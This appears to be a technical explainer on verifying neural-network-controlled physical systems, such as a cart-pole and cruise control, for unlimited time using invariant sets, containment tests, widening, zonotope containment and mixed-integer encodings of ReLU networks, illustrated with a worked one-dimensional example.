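# Proving neural feedback loops safe for unlimited time with invariant sets

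## Neural feedback loops and what it takes to be safe for all time

A neural feedback loop is a physical system, such as a quadrotor, a car or an inverted pendulum, steered by a neural network. Engineers call the physical system the *plant*. At each moment the network reads the plant's state, a list of numbers such as position, angle and speed, and computes the plant's next input. That input changes the state, the network reads the new state, and the cycle repeats. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses this name, while other papers use "neural network control system" or "neural network controlled system".

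Verifying such a loop means proving that its state never enters a region the specification forbids. Simulation cannot prove this, because it covers only the starting points and disturbances that somebody tried. Most verification tools compute, for each time step, a set containing every state the loop can reach, but they stop after a fixed number of steps. A loop that runs for months needs a guarantee without a time limit, which an invariant set can provide. No trajectory that starts in an invariant set ever leaves it, so if the set contains no forbidden state, every trajectory that starts there is safe for all time. The intended use in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) is certification, where a vendor gives a regulator a finished controller and the regulator must judge it as it stands.

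### The loop in symbols

In discrete time the plant moves in steps. If x is the present state, u the input and w the disturbance, the next state is

x⁺ = f(x, u, w).

The disturbance w stands for what the model leaves out, such as gusts or friction. Its value is unknown in advance, but the analysis assumes that it stays within a stated bound at every step. The controller is a function u = π(x), and substituting it for u gives the *closed loop*, x⁺ = f(x, π(x), w). Everett and colleagues also allow a controller that receives only a noisy measurement of the state, and they assume a known bound on the noise, as they do for the disturbance.

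Here π is a feed-forward neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, and every layer except the last then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is then piecewise linear, meaning that the state space divides into regions and within each region the output is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

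A loop with a single state variable already shows most of the difficulties. Take

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

and let the specification permit the states with |x| ≤ 5. With u = 0 the plant is unstable, since every step multiplies x by 1.2. The controller pushes back with u = −clip(x, −1, 1), where clip returns x itself between −1 and 1 and the nearer of the two limits outside that range. Control engineers call this saturation; it models an actuator of limited strength. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of two neurons computes it exactly:

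u = −(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1).

For x below −1, both ReLU terms are zero and u = 1. Between −1 and 1, only ReLU(x + 1) is positive, which gives u = −x. Above 1, the two terms differ by 2, so u = −1. Without disturbance, the closed loop therefore sends x to 0.2x between −1 and 1, shrinking the state fivefold at each step. It sends x to 1.2x − 1 for x ≥ 1 and to 1.2x + 1 for x ≤ −1. In these outer regions u stays constant, so the plant's growth factor of 1.2 reappears.

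### What a finite-horizon proof covers

The *reachable set* R_t contains every state the loop can reach at step t from any allowed initial state under any allowed disturbance. R_0 is the set of initial states, and R_{t+1} is the set of all states that one step of the loop can produce from R_t. The *safe set* contains the states that the specification permits. A finite-horizon proof over N steps shows that R_0, R_1, …, R_N all lie in the safe set.

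Everett and colleagues regard computing reachable sets exactly as intractable, so they compute *over-approximations*, which are guaranteed to contain the true sets and are usually larger. If an over-approximation contains no forbidden state, neither does the true reachable set. But if the only forbidden states it contains are ones the loop never reaches, the proof fails even though the loop is safe.

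A proof that a loop is safe for N steps does not show that it is safe at step N + 1, even if the sets are exact. Suppose the example loop can start anywhere in [−4.6, 4.6]. In the worst case, it starts at x = 4.6 and w = 0.1 at every step, so the state follows x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.9. This map has a fixed point at 4.5, and each step multiplies the state's distance from it by 1.2. The distance grows from 0.1 to 0.43 after eight steps, when the state is 4.93 and still safe. After nine steps the distance is 0.516 and the state has left the safe set, yet an exact eight-step analysis would certify this loop. Starting from 4.501, the same disturbance takes 35 steps to drive the state out, so no fixed horizon is long enough to catch every such case.

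Over-approximation adds a difficulty of its own, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. The crudest method bounds the controller's output separately from the state and then assumes that any permitted output could accompany any state. Everett and colleagues object that no real controller applies both of its extreme outputs at every state. On the example loop, started in [−1, 1], the cost of that assumption is plain:

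| Step | True reachable set | Bound that treats x and u as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−2.3, 2.3] |
| 2 | [−0.16, 0.16] | [−3.86, 3.86] |
| 3 | [−0.132, 0.132] | [−5.732, 5.732] |

The true set shrinks towards the origin, while the computed one leaves the safe set at the third step.

Better methods track how u depends on x, but they also usually add some error at every step. How that error accumulates depends on the loop. Suppose a tool overestimates each end of the interval by 0.05 per step. The accumulated error never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.2) = 0.0625 where the loop shrinks distances fivefold, but it grows without limit where the loop stretches them by a factor of 1.2. Starting from [−4.5, 4.5], the true reachable set stays [−4.5, 4.5] at every step, yet this tool's bound would cross the limit of 5 at the seventh step.

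In more than one dimension, the shape of the computed set is a further source of error. A box drawn around a tilted or curved set includes corners that the loop cannot reach, and the next step carries those corners forward. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, call this build-up of error the *wrapping effect*. Cutting the set into smaller pieces and bounding each separately, as *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) does, reduces it. A tool can also bound several steps in one calculation, over a computation graph that contains several copies of the loop, instead of boxing the set after each step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between the two as a trade-off between computation and tightness. *TTT* (2024) introduces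 an algorithm for refining the analysis in time and reports computing reachable sets 20 to 70 per cent faster than earlier hand-tuned approaches at the same error. These guarantees still cover only a finite horizon, and Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that they do not readily extend to infinite time.

### Three conditions and an induction

The way out is to stop following the loop through time and to look for one set S that a single step cannot leave. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state the proof as three conditions:

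- every allowed initial state lies in S;
- if x lies in S, the next state lies in S, whatever the disturbance does within its bound;
- S lies inside the safe set.

The rest follows by induction on the number of steps. The loop starts in S, and if it is in S at step t, the one-step condition puts it in S at step t + 1. So it is in S at every step, and since S contains only safe states, it is always safe. The one-step condition must hold for every state in S, including many that the loop may never visit from its actual starting points. Zhou and Tripakis say this condition is often the hardest of the three to check.

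A single check covers every later step only because the loop obeys the same rule at every step. Everett and colleagues let the plant's matrices change with time, and for such a plant the one-step condition must hold for every matrix that can occur. The proof also depends on every assumption of the model, so its guarantee no longer holds if a gust exceeds the stated bound.

If a loop is safe for all time, a suitable S exists, because the union of the loop's reachable sets R_0, R_1, R_2, … meets all three conditions. The union contains the initial states, one step takes each R_t into R_{t+1}, and every state in the union is safe. In practice, though, this union may have no short description, and a tool needs a set it can represent and check, such as a box or a polyhedron.

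### The example solved by hand

For the one-dimensional loop the natural candidates are the intervals [−a, a]. Write g(x) = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) for one step without disturbance. This function is continuous, it increases everywhere, with slope 0.2 or 1.2, and g(−x) = −g(x). It therefore maps [−a, a] exactly onto [−g(a), g(a)], and the disturbance widens the result by 0.1 at each end. The interval is *robustly invariant*, meaning invariant under every disturbance within the bound, exactly when

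g(a) + 0.1 ≤ a.

For a ≤ 1, this condition is 0.2a + 0.1 ≤ a, which holds when a ≥ 0.125. For a ≥ 1, it is 1.2a − 0.9 ≤ a, which holds when a ≤ 4.5. So [−a, a] is robustly invariant exactly when 0.125 ≤ a ≤ 4.5.

The condition fails at both ends of the range, for different reasons. An interval that extends less than 0.125 on each side of the origin is too small to absorb the disturbance. For example, the state can move from 0.1 to 0.12, but this is harmless because it stays within 0.125 of the origin. Beyond 4.5, the system is unsafe because a steady disturbance of 0.1 drives the state out of the safe set permanently. The safe set itself, [−5, 5], is not invariant, since the state can move from 5 to 5.1 in one step.

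For a loop that starts in [−1, 1], any a between 1 and 4.5 completes the proof. The interval [−1, 1] can itself serve as S, so one line of arithmetic replaces the whole sequence of reachable sets. For a loop that starts in [−4.6, 4.6], no S exists because the state can leave the safe set at the ninth step.

### Continuous time

Many plants obey a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u, w), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. Harapanahalli and colleagues define the reachable set at time t as all the states the loop can occupy at t, starting from some initial state in the given set and under some disturbance signal within the bound. They call a set robustly forward invariant if, for every t ≥ 0, the states reachable from the set lie inside it. In continuous time, which has no "next state", a condition on the boundary of the set replaces the induction. This condition goes back to a 1942 theorem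 of Nagumo.

Digital controllers fall between the two settings because the plant evolves continuously while the network reads the state once per period δ. Song and colleagues turn such a loop into a discrete one by treating the map from x(t) to x(t + δ) as the step. If this map sends a set into itself, a state that starts in the set will be in it at every sampling instant. Proving that the state also stays safe between sampling instants requires a separate argument.

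### Invariant, inductive, control-invariant

Control engineers and logicians define "invariant" differently. For logicians, whose usage Zhou and Tripakis follow, an invariant is any condition that holds at every reachable state, and a condition is *inductive* if one step preserves it. If the example loop starts in [−1, 1], all its reachable states satisfy |x| ≤ 5, so logicians would call |x| ≤ 5 an invariant. It is not inductive, because one step can take 5 to 5.1. Control engineers would not call [−5, 5] invariant. Their definition ignores where the loop starts, and in discrete time it is the same as the logicians' "inductive". From here on, *invariant* has the engineers' meaning.

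Invariant sets are also called "forward invariant" or "positively invariant". Blanchini and Miani (2008) explain in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* that "positively" refers to positive times, because a trajectory that is in the set at time zero stays there from then on. The term is now used in machine learning too, where *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to a second network that marks out the set. The idea is far older than neural controllers, and Blanchini's 1999 survey, *Set invariance in control*, already listed 178 references. Blanchini and Miani trace much of their material to work from the early 1970s on a kind of dynamic game, and they recall that engineers abandoned the methods for a time because the computers of the day could not carry them out. They also connect invariant sets with Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions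 of the state that decrease along every trajectory. The states where such a function is below a small enough level form an invariant set, but some invariant sets do not come from any Lyapunov function.

In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a set S as *control-invariant* for a plant x⁺ = f(x, u) if, for every state in S, some admissible input u keeps the next state in S. Equivalently, S must lie inside its *predecessor* set, the states from which some admissible input leads into S in one step. The definition leaves the input free instead of fixing a controller, and the neural network in their work is part of the plant model.

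In the example, a set can be control-invariant without being invariant under the network. If the input can be any number with |u| ≤ 1, and the chosen u must work against every disturbance, the interval [−a, a] is control-invariant for 0.1 ≤ a ≤ 4.5. The lower limit is 0.1 because the controller can cancel 1.2x completely near the origin, which leaves only the disturbance. The interval [−0.11, 0.11] is thus control-invariant, yet with the network in the loop the state can move from 0.11 to 0.122. The interval [−4.5, 4.5] is also control-invariant, but with a badly trained network that always outputs zero, the state would move from 4.5 to 5.4 in one step even without disturbance. Control invariance shows that the plant and its actuators make safety possible, but not that a given network achieves it. Conversely, if a set is invariant for a loop whose network respects the input limits, it is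 also control-invariant, because the network's output is an input that keeps the state in the set.

The free input also changes what "for all time" means. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) proved that feedback can keep an uncertain system in a region forever, from at least one starting state, exactly when the region contains what is now called a control-invariant set. He also constructed a one-dimensional system in which some states can stay in the region for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever, because no single choice of inputs works for every number of steps. Under a compactness condition, which holds for instance when the region has finitely many states and there are finitely many available inputs, states that can stay for any fixed number of steps can also stay forever. With a fixed controller, no such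 condition is needed, because a loop that is safe over N steps for every N is safe for all time. The only obstacle is that checking one horizon after another never ends.

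## Ending a forward computation when a reachable set falls inside an earlier one

A tool that computes reachable sets one step at a time can sometimes stop with a proof that the system is safe for all time. After each step, it runs a *containment test*, which checks whether the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier sets. If it does, every later state also lies in that union, which the tool has already checked is safe.

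### The algorithm and its proof

Let X₀ be a safe set that contains every allowed initial state. The tool also needs a routine, usually called *post*, that takes a set of states and returns an over-approximation of everything one step can produce from it. For k = 1, 2, 3, … the algorithm then does the following:

1. compute X_k = post(X_{k−1});
2. if X_k contains a forbidden state, which may be there only through approximation error, stop without an answer;
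3. if X_k ⊆ X₀ ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1}, stop with a proof of safety for all time.

It can happen that neither stopping condition ever holds, and then the algorithm runs for ever.

The third operation gives a proof because the union U = X₀ ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1} is invariant when the test succeeds. Any state in U belongs to some X_i with i ≤ k − 1, so the next state lies in X_{i+1}. If i < k − 1, X_{i+1} is one of the sets that make up U. If i = k − 1, the next state lies in X_k, which the test has shown to be inside U. One step therefore maps U into itself under every disturbance within the bound. U also contains the initial states and no forbidden ones, so it is the kind of invariant set the induction needs, and the tool does not have to search for one separately.

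The proof relies on the true next state and requires only that post's output contain it. When post is applied to a subset of an earlier input, it may return a set that is not contained in the earlier output. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, point this out for a related problem, networks that apply one layer repeatedly until its output settles. If a tool continued after a successful test, its next computed set might therefore extend outside U, even though the loop itself could not leave U.

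A special case is X_k ⊆ X₀, where every trajectory is back in the initial set after k steps, so the bounds for those k steps apply again from there. X₀ need not be invariant. For example, a loop might rotate the plane by 90 degrees and shrink it by a tenth at each step, starting from the box |x| ≤ 2, |y| ≤ 1. After one step the box is |x| ≤ 0.9, |y| ≤ 1.8, which does not fit inside X₀. After two steps it is |x| ≤ 1.62, |y| ≤ 0.81, which does. A tool that bounds k steps in a single calculation, without computing the sets in between, must separately prove that the loop is safe at the intermediate steps.

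### Sets that are too tight to close

The test can fail on a safe loop even when every set is exact. One example is the one-dimensional loop from the previous section, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, started in X₀ = [2, 3].

| Step | Exact set | Set rounded outward to multiples of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| 1 | [1.3, 2.7] | [1.3, 2.7] |
| 2 | [0.46, 2.34] | [0.45, 2.35] |
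| 3 | [−0.008, 1.908] | [−0.05, 1.95] |
| 4 | [−0.1016, 1.3896] | [−0.15, 1.45] |
| 5 | [−0.1203, 0.7675] | [−0.15, 0.85] |
| 6 | [−0.1241, 0.2535] | (finished) |

From step 3 onwards, the lower end of the exact set follows the rule l⁺ = 0.2l − 0.1. Its distance from −0.125 shrinks fivefold at each step but never reaches zero, so every new set extends slightly lower than all the earlier ones. The test therefore keeps failing, by less than 0.004 at step 6 and by a negligible amount at step 60.

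Rounding each set outward after each step makes the computation less accurate, but it adds enough slack for one set to fall inside an earlier one, which did not happen in the exact computation. The fifth rounded set, [−0.15, 0.85], lies inside the fourth, [−0.15, 1.45], which completes the proof. The invariant set is the union of the first five rounded sets, [−0.15, 3].

Rounding also guarantees that the computation ends. There are 201 multiples of 0.05 from −5 to 5, so only 20,301 intervals have both ends at such multiples. A sequence of rounded sets must therefore either leave the safe set or eventually repeat an interval, and a repeated interval passes the test. However, the computation can end without proving safety. Suppose the loop starts in [4, 4.4], from which it stays safe for all time, and the tool rounds outward to whole numbers. The first step gives [3, 5]. The second step moves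 the upper end from 5 to 5.1, which is outside the safe set, so the tool stops without an answer. If it rounds to multiples of 0.05 instead, the upper end stays at 4.4.

Program analysts face the same difficulty when they bound the variables of a software loop that has no fixed number of rounds. In the usual method, as Müller and colleagues describe it, the analyst replaces S at each round with a set that covers both S and post(S), and often has to add *widening* to make the process end. To widen a set, the tool finds the bounds that are still moving and deliberately pushes each one outward in one jump, either to the next value on a prepared list or, in the crudest version, to infinity.

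In the example, the accumulated sets are [2, 3], [1.3, 3], [0.46, 3], [−0.008, 3] and so on, with only the lower end still moving. If the tool lowers that end to −0.5, one step maps [−0.5, 3] to [−0.2, 2.7], which lies inside it, so the computation can end. Any value between −4.5 and −0.125 would have worked. A lower end of −5 is too low, and minus infinity brings in forbidden states immediately.

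The tool can recover some of the lost precision by *narrowing*, which replaces the closed set S with X₀ ∪ post(S). With exact steps, this turns [−0.5, 3] into [−0.2, 3] and then into [−0.14, 3]. Each of these sets is still invariant, so the tool can stop narrowing after any step.

How far to widen is a matter of judgement, and no rule works for every loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every neural feedback loop whether it ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even if the network is limited to six hidden layers and three outputs, and the plant only passes those outputs on as the next state. Since their loops start from a single state, simulation would eventually expose the unsafe ones, so any sound proof method must fail on some of the safe ones.

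### What a containment test costs

In one dimension, testing containment means comparing end points. With more state variables, the computation required depends on how the tool describes its sets.

Checking containment takes the least computation for boxes, at two comparisons per state variable. It takes only slightly more for *template polyhedra*, whose facets all face in directions from one fixed list, the template. Two polyhedra with the same template differ only in how far out each facet lies. If the inner polyhedron's bounds are all tight, meaning that it touches each of them, one comparison per direction determines whether the outer polyhedron contains it.

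For general polytopes, the difficulty of checking containment depends on how the outer one is described. If it is defined by a list of inequalities, the tool maximises the left-hand side of each inequality over the inner set and checks the result against the limit. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that this takes polynomial time. If the outer polytope is given as a list of corners and the inner one as inequalities, the problem is co-NP-complete, a result that *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) credits to Freund and Orlin, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Some of the best bounding methods for neural networks produce linear inequalities that relate a network's outputs to its inputs, and a tool has to eliminate the inputs before it can compare sets of outputs. Müller and colleagues point out that this elimination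 is also co-NP-hard.

Many reachability tools use *zonotopes*, sets formed by adding to a centre every combination of some fixed vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Zonotopes suit neural networks because a linear layer maps each zonotope exactly onto another zonotope, but containment between them is harder to check. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) describes the problem as co-NP-hard and analyses the shortcut that most people use, a linear program due to Sadraddini and Tedrake. The program expresses each generator of the inner zonotope through the generators of the outer one and adds up the absolute coefficients on each outer generator. If it can keep every sum at or below 1, the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one.

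For example, take two zonotopes centred at the origin, an outer one with generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) and an inner one with generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4). The first inner generator is 0.25 times the sum of the outer generators, and the second is 0.2 times their difference. For each outer generator, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. This is below the limit of 1, so the inner zonotope fits, and it would still fit if it were slightly more than twice as large.

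A sum above 1 usually leaves containment undecided, because the inner zonotope may fit even when the linear program fails to show it. Kulmburg and colleagues prove that, for zonotopes with the same centre, the program overstates the scaling needed to make the inner one fit by at most a factor of √m, where m is the number of inner generators. They also prove that the test is exact when the outer zonotope is a parallelotope, meaning it has exactly as many independent generators as dimensions.

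That case is useful because a tool can arrange for it. Zonotopes gain generators as they pass through ReLU layers, and tools periodically replace them with slightly larger zonotopes that have fewer generators. Müller and colleagues build on this by using a set that adds a box to a parallelotope. Their containment test is sufficient but not necessary, and its running time grows with the cube of the dimension. They estimate that the linear program's running time grows with about the sixth power, and they consider it intractable above roughly 50 dimensions. Most plants in this field have far fewer state variables than that. The replacement also adds slack, which may allow the containment test to succeed, as the example loop showed.

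However, the algorithm must check whether the newest set lies in the union of the earlier sets, which can be true even when no single earlier set contains it. For example, [0, 2] lies in [−1, 1] ∪ [1, 3] but in neither interval alone. A tool can test this by removing the first earlier set from the newest one, cutting the remainder into convex pieces, removing the second earlier set from each piece, and continuing until nothing is left or it runs out of earlier sets. Subtracting a box in n dimensions can leave 2n pieces, and subtracting a polytope can leave one piece per facet, so the number of pieces may multiply with every earlier set.

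Checking whether a union of sets covers another set is hard in general, even when all the sets are boxes. If we cut the unit cube in half along each axis, the two halves can represent "true" and "false" for one logical variable. A box formed by intersecting such halves then corresponds to a condition such as "A is true and C is false", and a union of these boxes covers the cube exactly when every assignment of truth values satisfies at least one of the conditions. Deciding whether this is so is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

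Subtraction is even harder with zonotopes, because what remains is not a zonotope. Comparing the newest set with each earlier set separately takes less computation. This test is sound and would have been enough in the example, where the fifth rounded set lay inside the fourth, but it can let the computation continue for many steps after the earlier sets together contain the newest one.

### Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity

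Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, applied the algorithm to neural feedback loops and presented it as the first method to prove such loops safe for unlimited time. Their controllers are networks trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a reward. Each network has one output for each of a few possible actions, and the plant receives the action with the highest output.

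Each X_t is a finite union of template polyhedra. To compute the next union, the tool takes every combination of a polyhedron in X_t, an action, and a case of the plant's equations, such as "the ball is in the air" or "the ball hits the ground". For each combination and each template direction, it solves a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solution is the next state farthest in that direction, subject to three constraints: the present state lies in the polyhedron, the network chooses that action, and the next state obeys the plant's equations. The optimum fixes the position of one facet of the new polyhedron.

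The whole-number variables allow an exact description of the network. For a ReLU neuron with input s and output z, the tool adds a variable b that is 0 or 1, a large constant M, and the constraints

0 ≤ z − s ≤ M·b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − b).

If b = 0, the constraints force z = s, which is possible only when s is not negative. If b = 1, they force z = 0 and s ≤ 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU function, provided M is larger than any value the neuron can take.

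Such a program cannot include sines, products or other nonlinear terms from the plant's equations, so the tool replaces them with a lookup table. It bounds the variables in those terms with a box, divides the box into cells, and computes an interval for the result in each cell. It splits cells until the intervals are as narrow as the user wants. Additional integer variables select the cell that applies. Both the table and the polyhedron around the next states of each combination introduce over-approximation.

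The tests covered three control tasks, with a limit of 300 seconds per proof. Each network had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other two tasks. The averages include only successful proofs.

| Task | Sets | Proved safe | Steps until closure | Polyhedra at the end | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
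| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, no noise | custom template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noise 0.05 | custom template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | custom template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | custom template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

In the first task, the controller must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards now and then. The ball has two state variables, height and speed, and even boxes were enough to reach closure. Octagons are boxes with extra facets for the sums and differences of pairs of variables. At 0.1 seconds per step, closure after 237 steps means about 24 seconds of motion. For cart-pole with the short step, closure came after 0.027 seconds.

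The cruise control task has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The car in front drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the network makes the second car accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The loop is safe as long as the gap between the cars stays positive. Boxes and octagons both failed on this task, and Bacci and colleagues use a single network to illustrate why.

A box bounds the two positions separately, so it includes states where the second car is as far forward as it can be and the first is as far back as it can be, even if no trajectory combines the two. The computed gap therefore soon reaches zero. Octagons also bound the gap itself, but they still bound each position, and both cars keep moving down the road. Each new octagon lies farther along than the last, so none ever falls inside an earlier one. Exact sets would have the same problem, and rounding doesn't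 help as it did in the one-dimensional example, because a car that never stops has no bounded invariant set.

The custom template has facets for the gap, the difference in speed, the front car's speed and the rear car's acceleration, but none for either car's position, so its polyhedra are unbounded along the road. A set computed after 400 steps can therefore lie inside one computed after 300, even though the cars have moved nearly 300 metres in between. Ignoring position loses nothing essential, since the network's only inputs are the gap and its own car's speed, and neither depends on where the cars are on the road. Bacci and colleagues chose this template by hand from their knowledge of the task.

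The published starting region includes states where a crash is unavoidable whatever the network does, so the 20 proofs presumably used slightly different values. The region has the front car at 40 to 50 metres and the rear car at 0 to 10 metres, with the rear car driving at 36 m/s. At the smallest gap, 30 metres, the rear car is closing in at 8 m/s and needs 32 metres to eliminate that speed difference at 1 m/s².

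When observation noise shifted the measured gap and speed by at most 0.05, the number of proofs dropped from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the controllers remain safe, but their algorithm cannot show that a controller is unsafe. The other 17 runs ended without an answer or at the time limit, and some of those controllers may be safe. The noise makes the proof harder as well as the control task, because near a switching point the analysis has to follow both actions.

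In cart-pole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, which must stay within 12 degrees of upright. Boxes and octagons over all four variables failed again. The custom template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular speed, and it leaves the cart's position and speed unbounded. This is a bigger drawback here because the cart-pole networks do take those two variables as inputs, so the proof has to hold for any position and speed of the cart, including combinations that never occur. The guarantee also has a gap, because no finite M is large enough for every possible position. Strictly, the proof covers only the positions and speeds for which M suffices. Bacci and colleagues found the shorter time step helpful, though the number of controllers proved safe differs by only one out of six.

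A simpler method failed on every controller. It first works out from the network alone the range of observations that can lead to each action, then analyses the plant with those ranges in place of the network.

Some later work returned to a fixed horizon. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) keeps the template polyhedra and mixed-integer programs but applies them to controllers that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. It computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. A containment test would be of little use for such a controller because it typically gives every action some small probability in every state, so a set would have to remain invariant under every possible sequence of actions. *VESPA* (2026) passes boxes or zonotopes through decision-tree controllers, also up to a horizon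 fixed in advance.

### Sampled and continuous time

When the plant moves continuously and the network samples its state once per period, the containment test should compare only the sets at sampling instants. A reachable set computed partway through a period may lie inside X₀, but this does not prove the loop safe for unlimited time. The plant is still driven by the control input computed from the last sample, whereas a trajectory that starts in X₀ begins with a new sample.

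The motion between instants needs a safety check but no containment test. For each X_i, the tool computes a second set that covers every state the plant can pass through during the period that begins in X_i, and checks that this set contains no forbidden state. Once the containment test succeeds, every later period begins in one of the sets X₀, …, X_{k−1}, so these checks cover the motion between instants for all time.

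If the controller reacts continuously, the computation can stop at any time T when the reachable set lies inside X₀, provided the tool has bounded the whole motion from time 0 to T. Every trajectory is then back in X₀ at time T, so the same bounds apply to the next stretch of length T and to every later one.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) treats both cases with one method. It divides the state space into cells, records which cells the loop can move to from each cell, and follows the reachable cells forward until they settle into an invariant set. In a test that started from positions within 10 metres and angles within 10 degrees of zero, the reachable set shrank to a small area in the middle of the state space. The paper gives final sets for controllers that act 1, 2 and 10 times per second and for one that acts continuously. Like rounding to multiples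 of 0.05, using finitely many cells allows only finitely many sets, so the computation cannot keep approaching a limit without reaching it.

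## Checking in discrete time that a given set maps into itself

A forward computation builds its invariant set as it runs. Often, though, a candidate set is already available, perhaps from an engineer's guess based on simulations or from an optimiser. The main remaining task is then the *one-step check*, which either proves that one step of the loop takes every state in the set back into the set or finds a state for which it does not.

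### One maximisation per facet

Let the candidate S be a polytope, the set of states x with Hx ≤ h. Each row H_i of the matrix H gives the outward direction of one facet, and the number h_i fixes how far out that facet lies. The next state is in S when it satisfies every row. S is therefore robustly invariant exactly when, for every i,

max H_i f(x, π(x), w) ≤ h_i,

where the maximum runs over all x in S and all w within the bound. A polytope with k facets needs k of these maximisations, and a tool can run them in parallel. It can also stop each one early. Any guaranteed upper bound that does not exceed h_i settles the facet, and a single state and disturbance with a value above h_i refute the whole set.

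In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the interval [−2, 2] has two facets, x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ 2. The largest next state from this interval is 2.4 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.5, reached from x = 2 with w = 0.1. By symmetry the smallest is −1.5, so the interval maps into itself with a margin of 0.5 at each end.

For a trained network, we cannot read off the maximum like this. The function usually has many local maxima, and a gradient search may stop at a poor one. The value it returns is then below the true maximum, so it cannot prove that the set maps into itself. Mixed-integer programming and bound propagation give guaranteed upper bounds on the maximum.

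### The network as a mixed-integer program

The encoding of a ReLU neuron in the previous section used one large constant M for everything. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use separate bounds for each neuron. If the neuron's input s always lies between L and U, its output z satisfies

0 ≤ z − s ≤ −L·b and 0 ≤ z ≤ U·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

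As before, b = 0 selects the branch z = s and b = 1 the branch z = 0.

Some neurons need no binary variable. When L ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and the tool encodes it as z = s, and when U ≤ 0, the tool encodes it as z = 0. Tjeng and colleagues call the remaining neurons *unstable*.

In the example, the two hidden neurons have inputs x + 1 and x − 1. On [−2, 2] these range over [−1, 3] and [−3, 1], so both neurons are unstable. The check of the upper facet becomes: maximise

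1.2x − z₁ + z₂ + 1 + w

subject to −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1 and

- 0 ≤ z₁ − (x + 1) ≤ b₁ and 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 3(1 − b₁);
- 0 ≤ z₂ − (x − 1) ≤ 3b₂ and 0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1 − b₂.

The solver first lets b₁ and b₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This *relaxation* allows more combinations than the network does, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. For each neuron, the relaxation replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a triangle whose upper edge is the line z = U(s − L)/(U − L). If the bound is too high, the solver uses *branch-and-bound*. It picks a binary variable, solves one program with that variable set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and repeats this within each branch until the bounds are good enough.

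Here the relaxation gives 1.5, at x = 2, and the solver can stop without branching. With M = 10 in place of every −L and U, the relaxation would give 6.0. The solver would then have to branch on b₂, which gives 1.5 in one branch and 0.3 in the other.

### When the answer is exact

The program describes the loop exactly if the network uses ReLU, the plant is linear, and S and the disturbance bound are polytopes. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) extends this to *piecewise affine* plants, which follow a different linear-plus-constant rule in each of several regions. Its encoding gives each region a binary variable and a copy of the state and input. Exactly one binary variable equals 1. If the regions are bounded, the constraints force the copies for all other regions to zero. Combining these constraints with the ReLU constraints gives a mixed-integer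 model of the closed loop.

Given enough time, an exact method either proves that S is invariant or finds a state in S whose successor lies outside S. If the solver hits a time limit first, as Tjeng and colleagues note, the method behaves like an approximate one and leaves some cases undecided. The usual solvers also work in floating-point arithmetic and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, so a margin smaller than that tolerance does not prove invariance.

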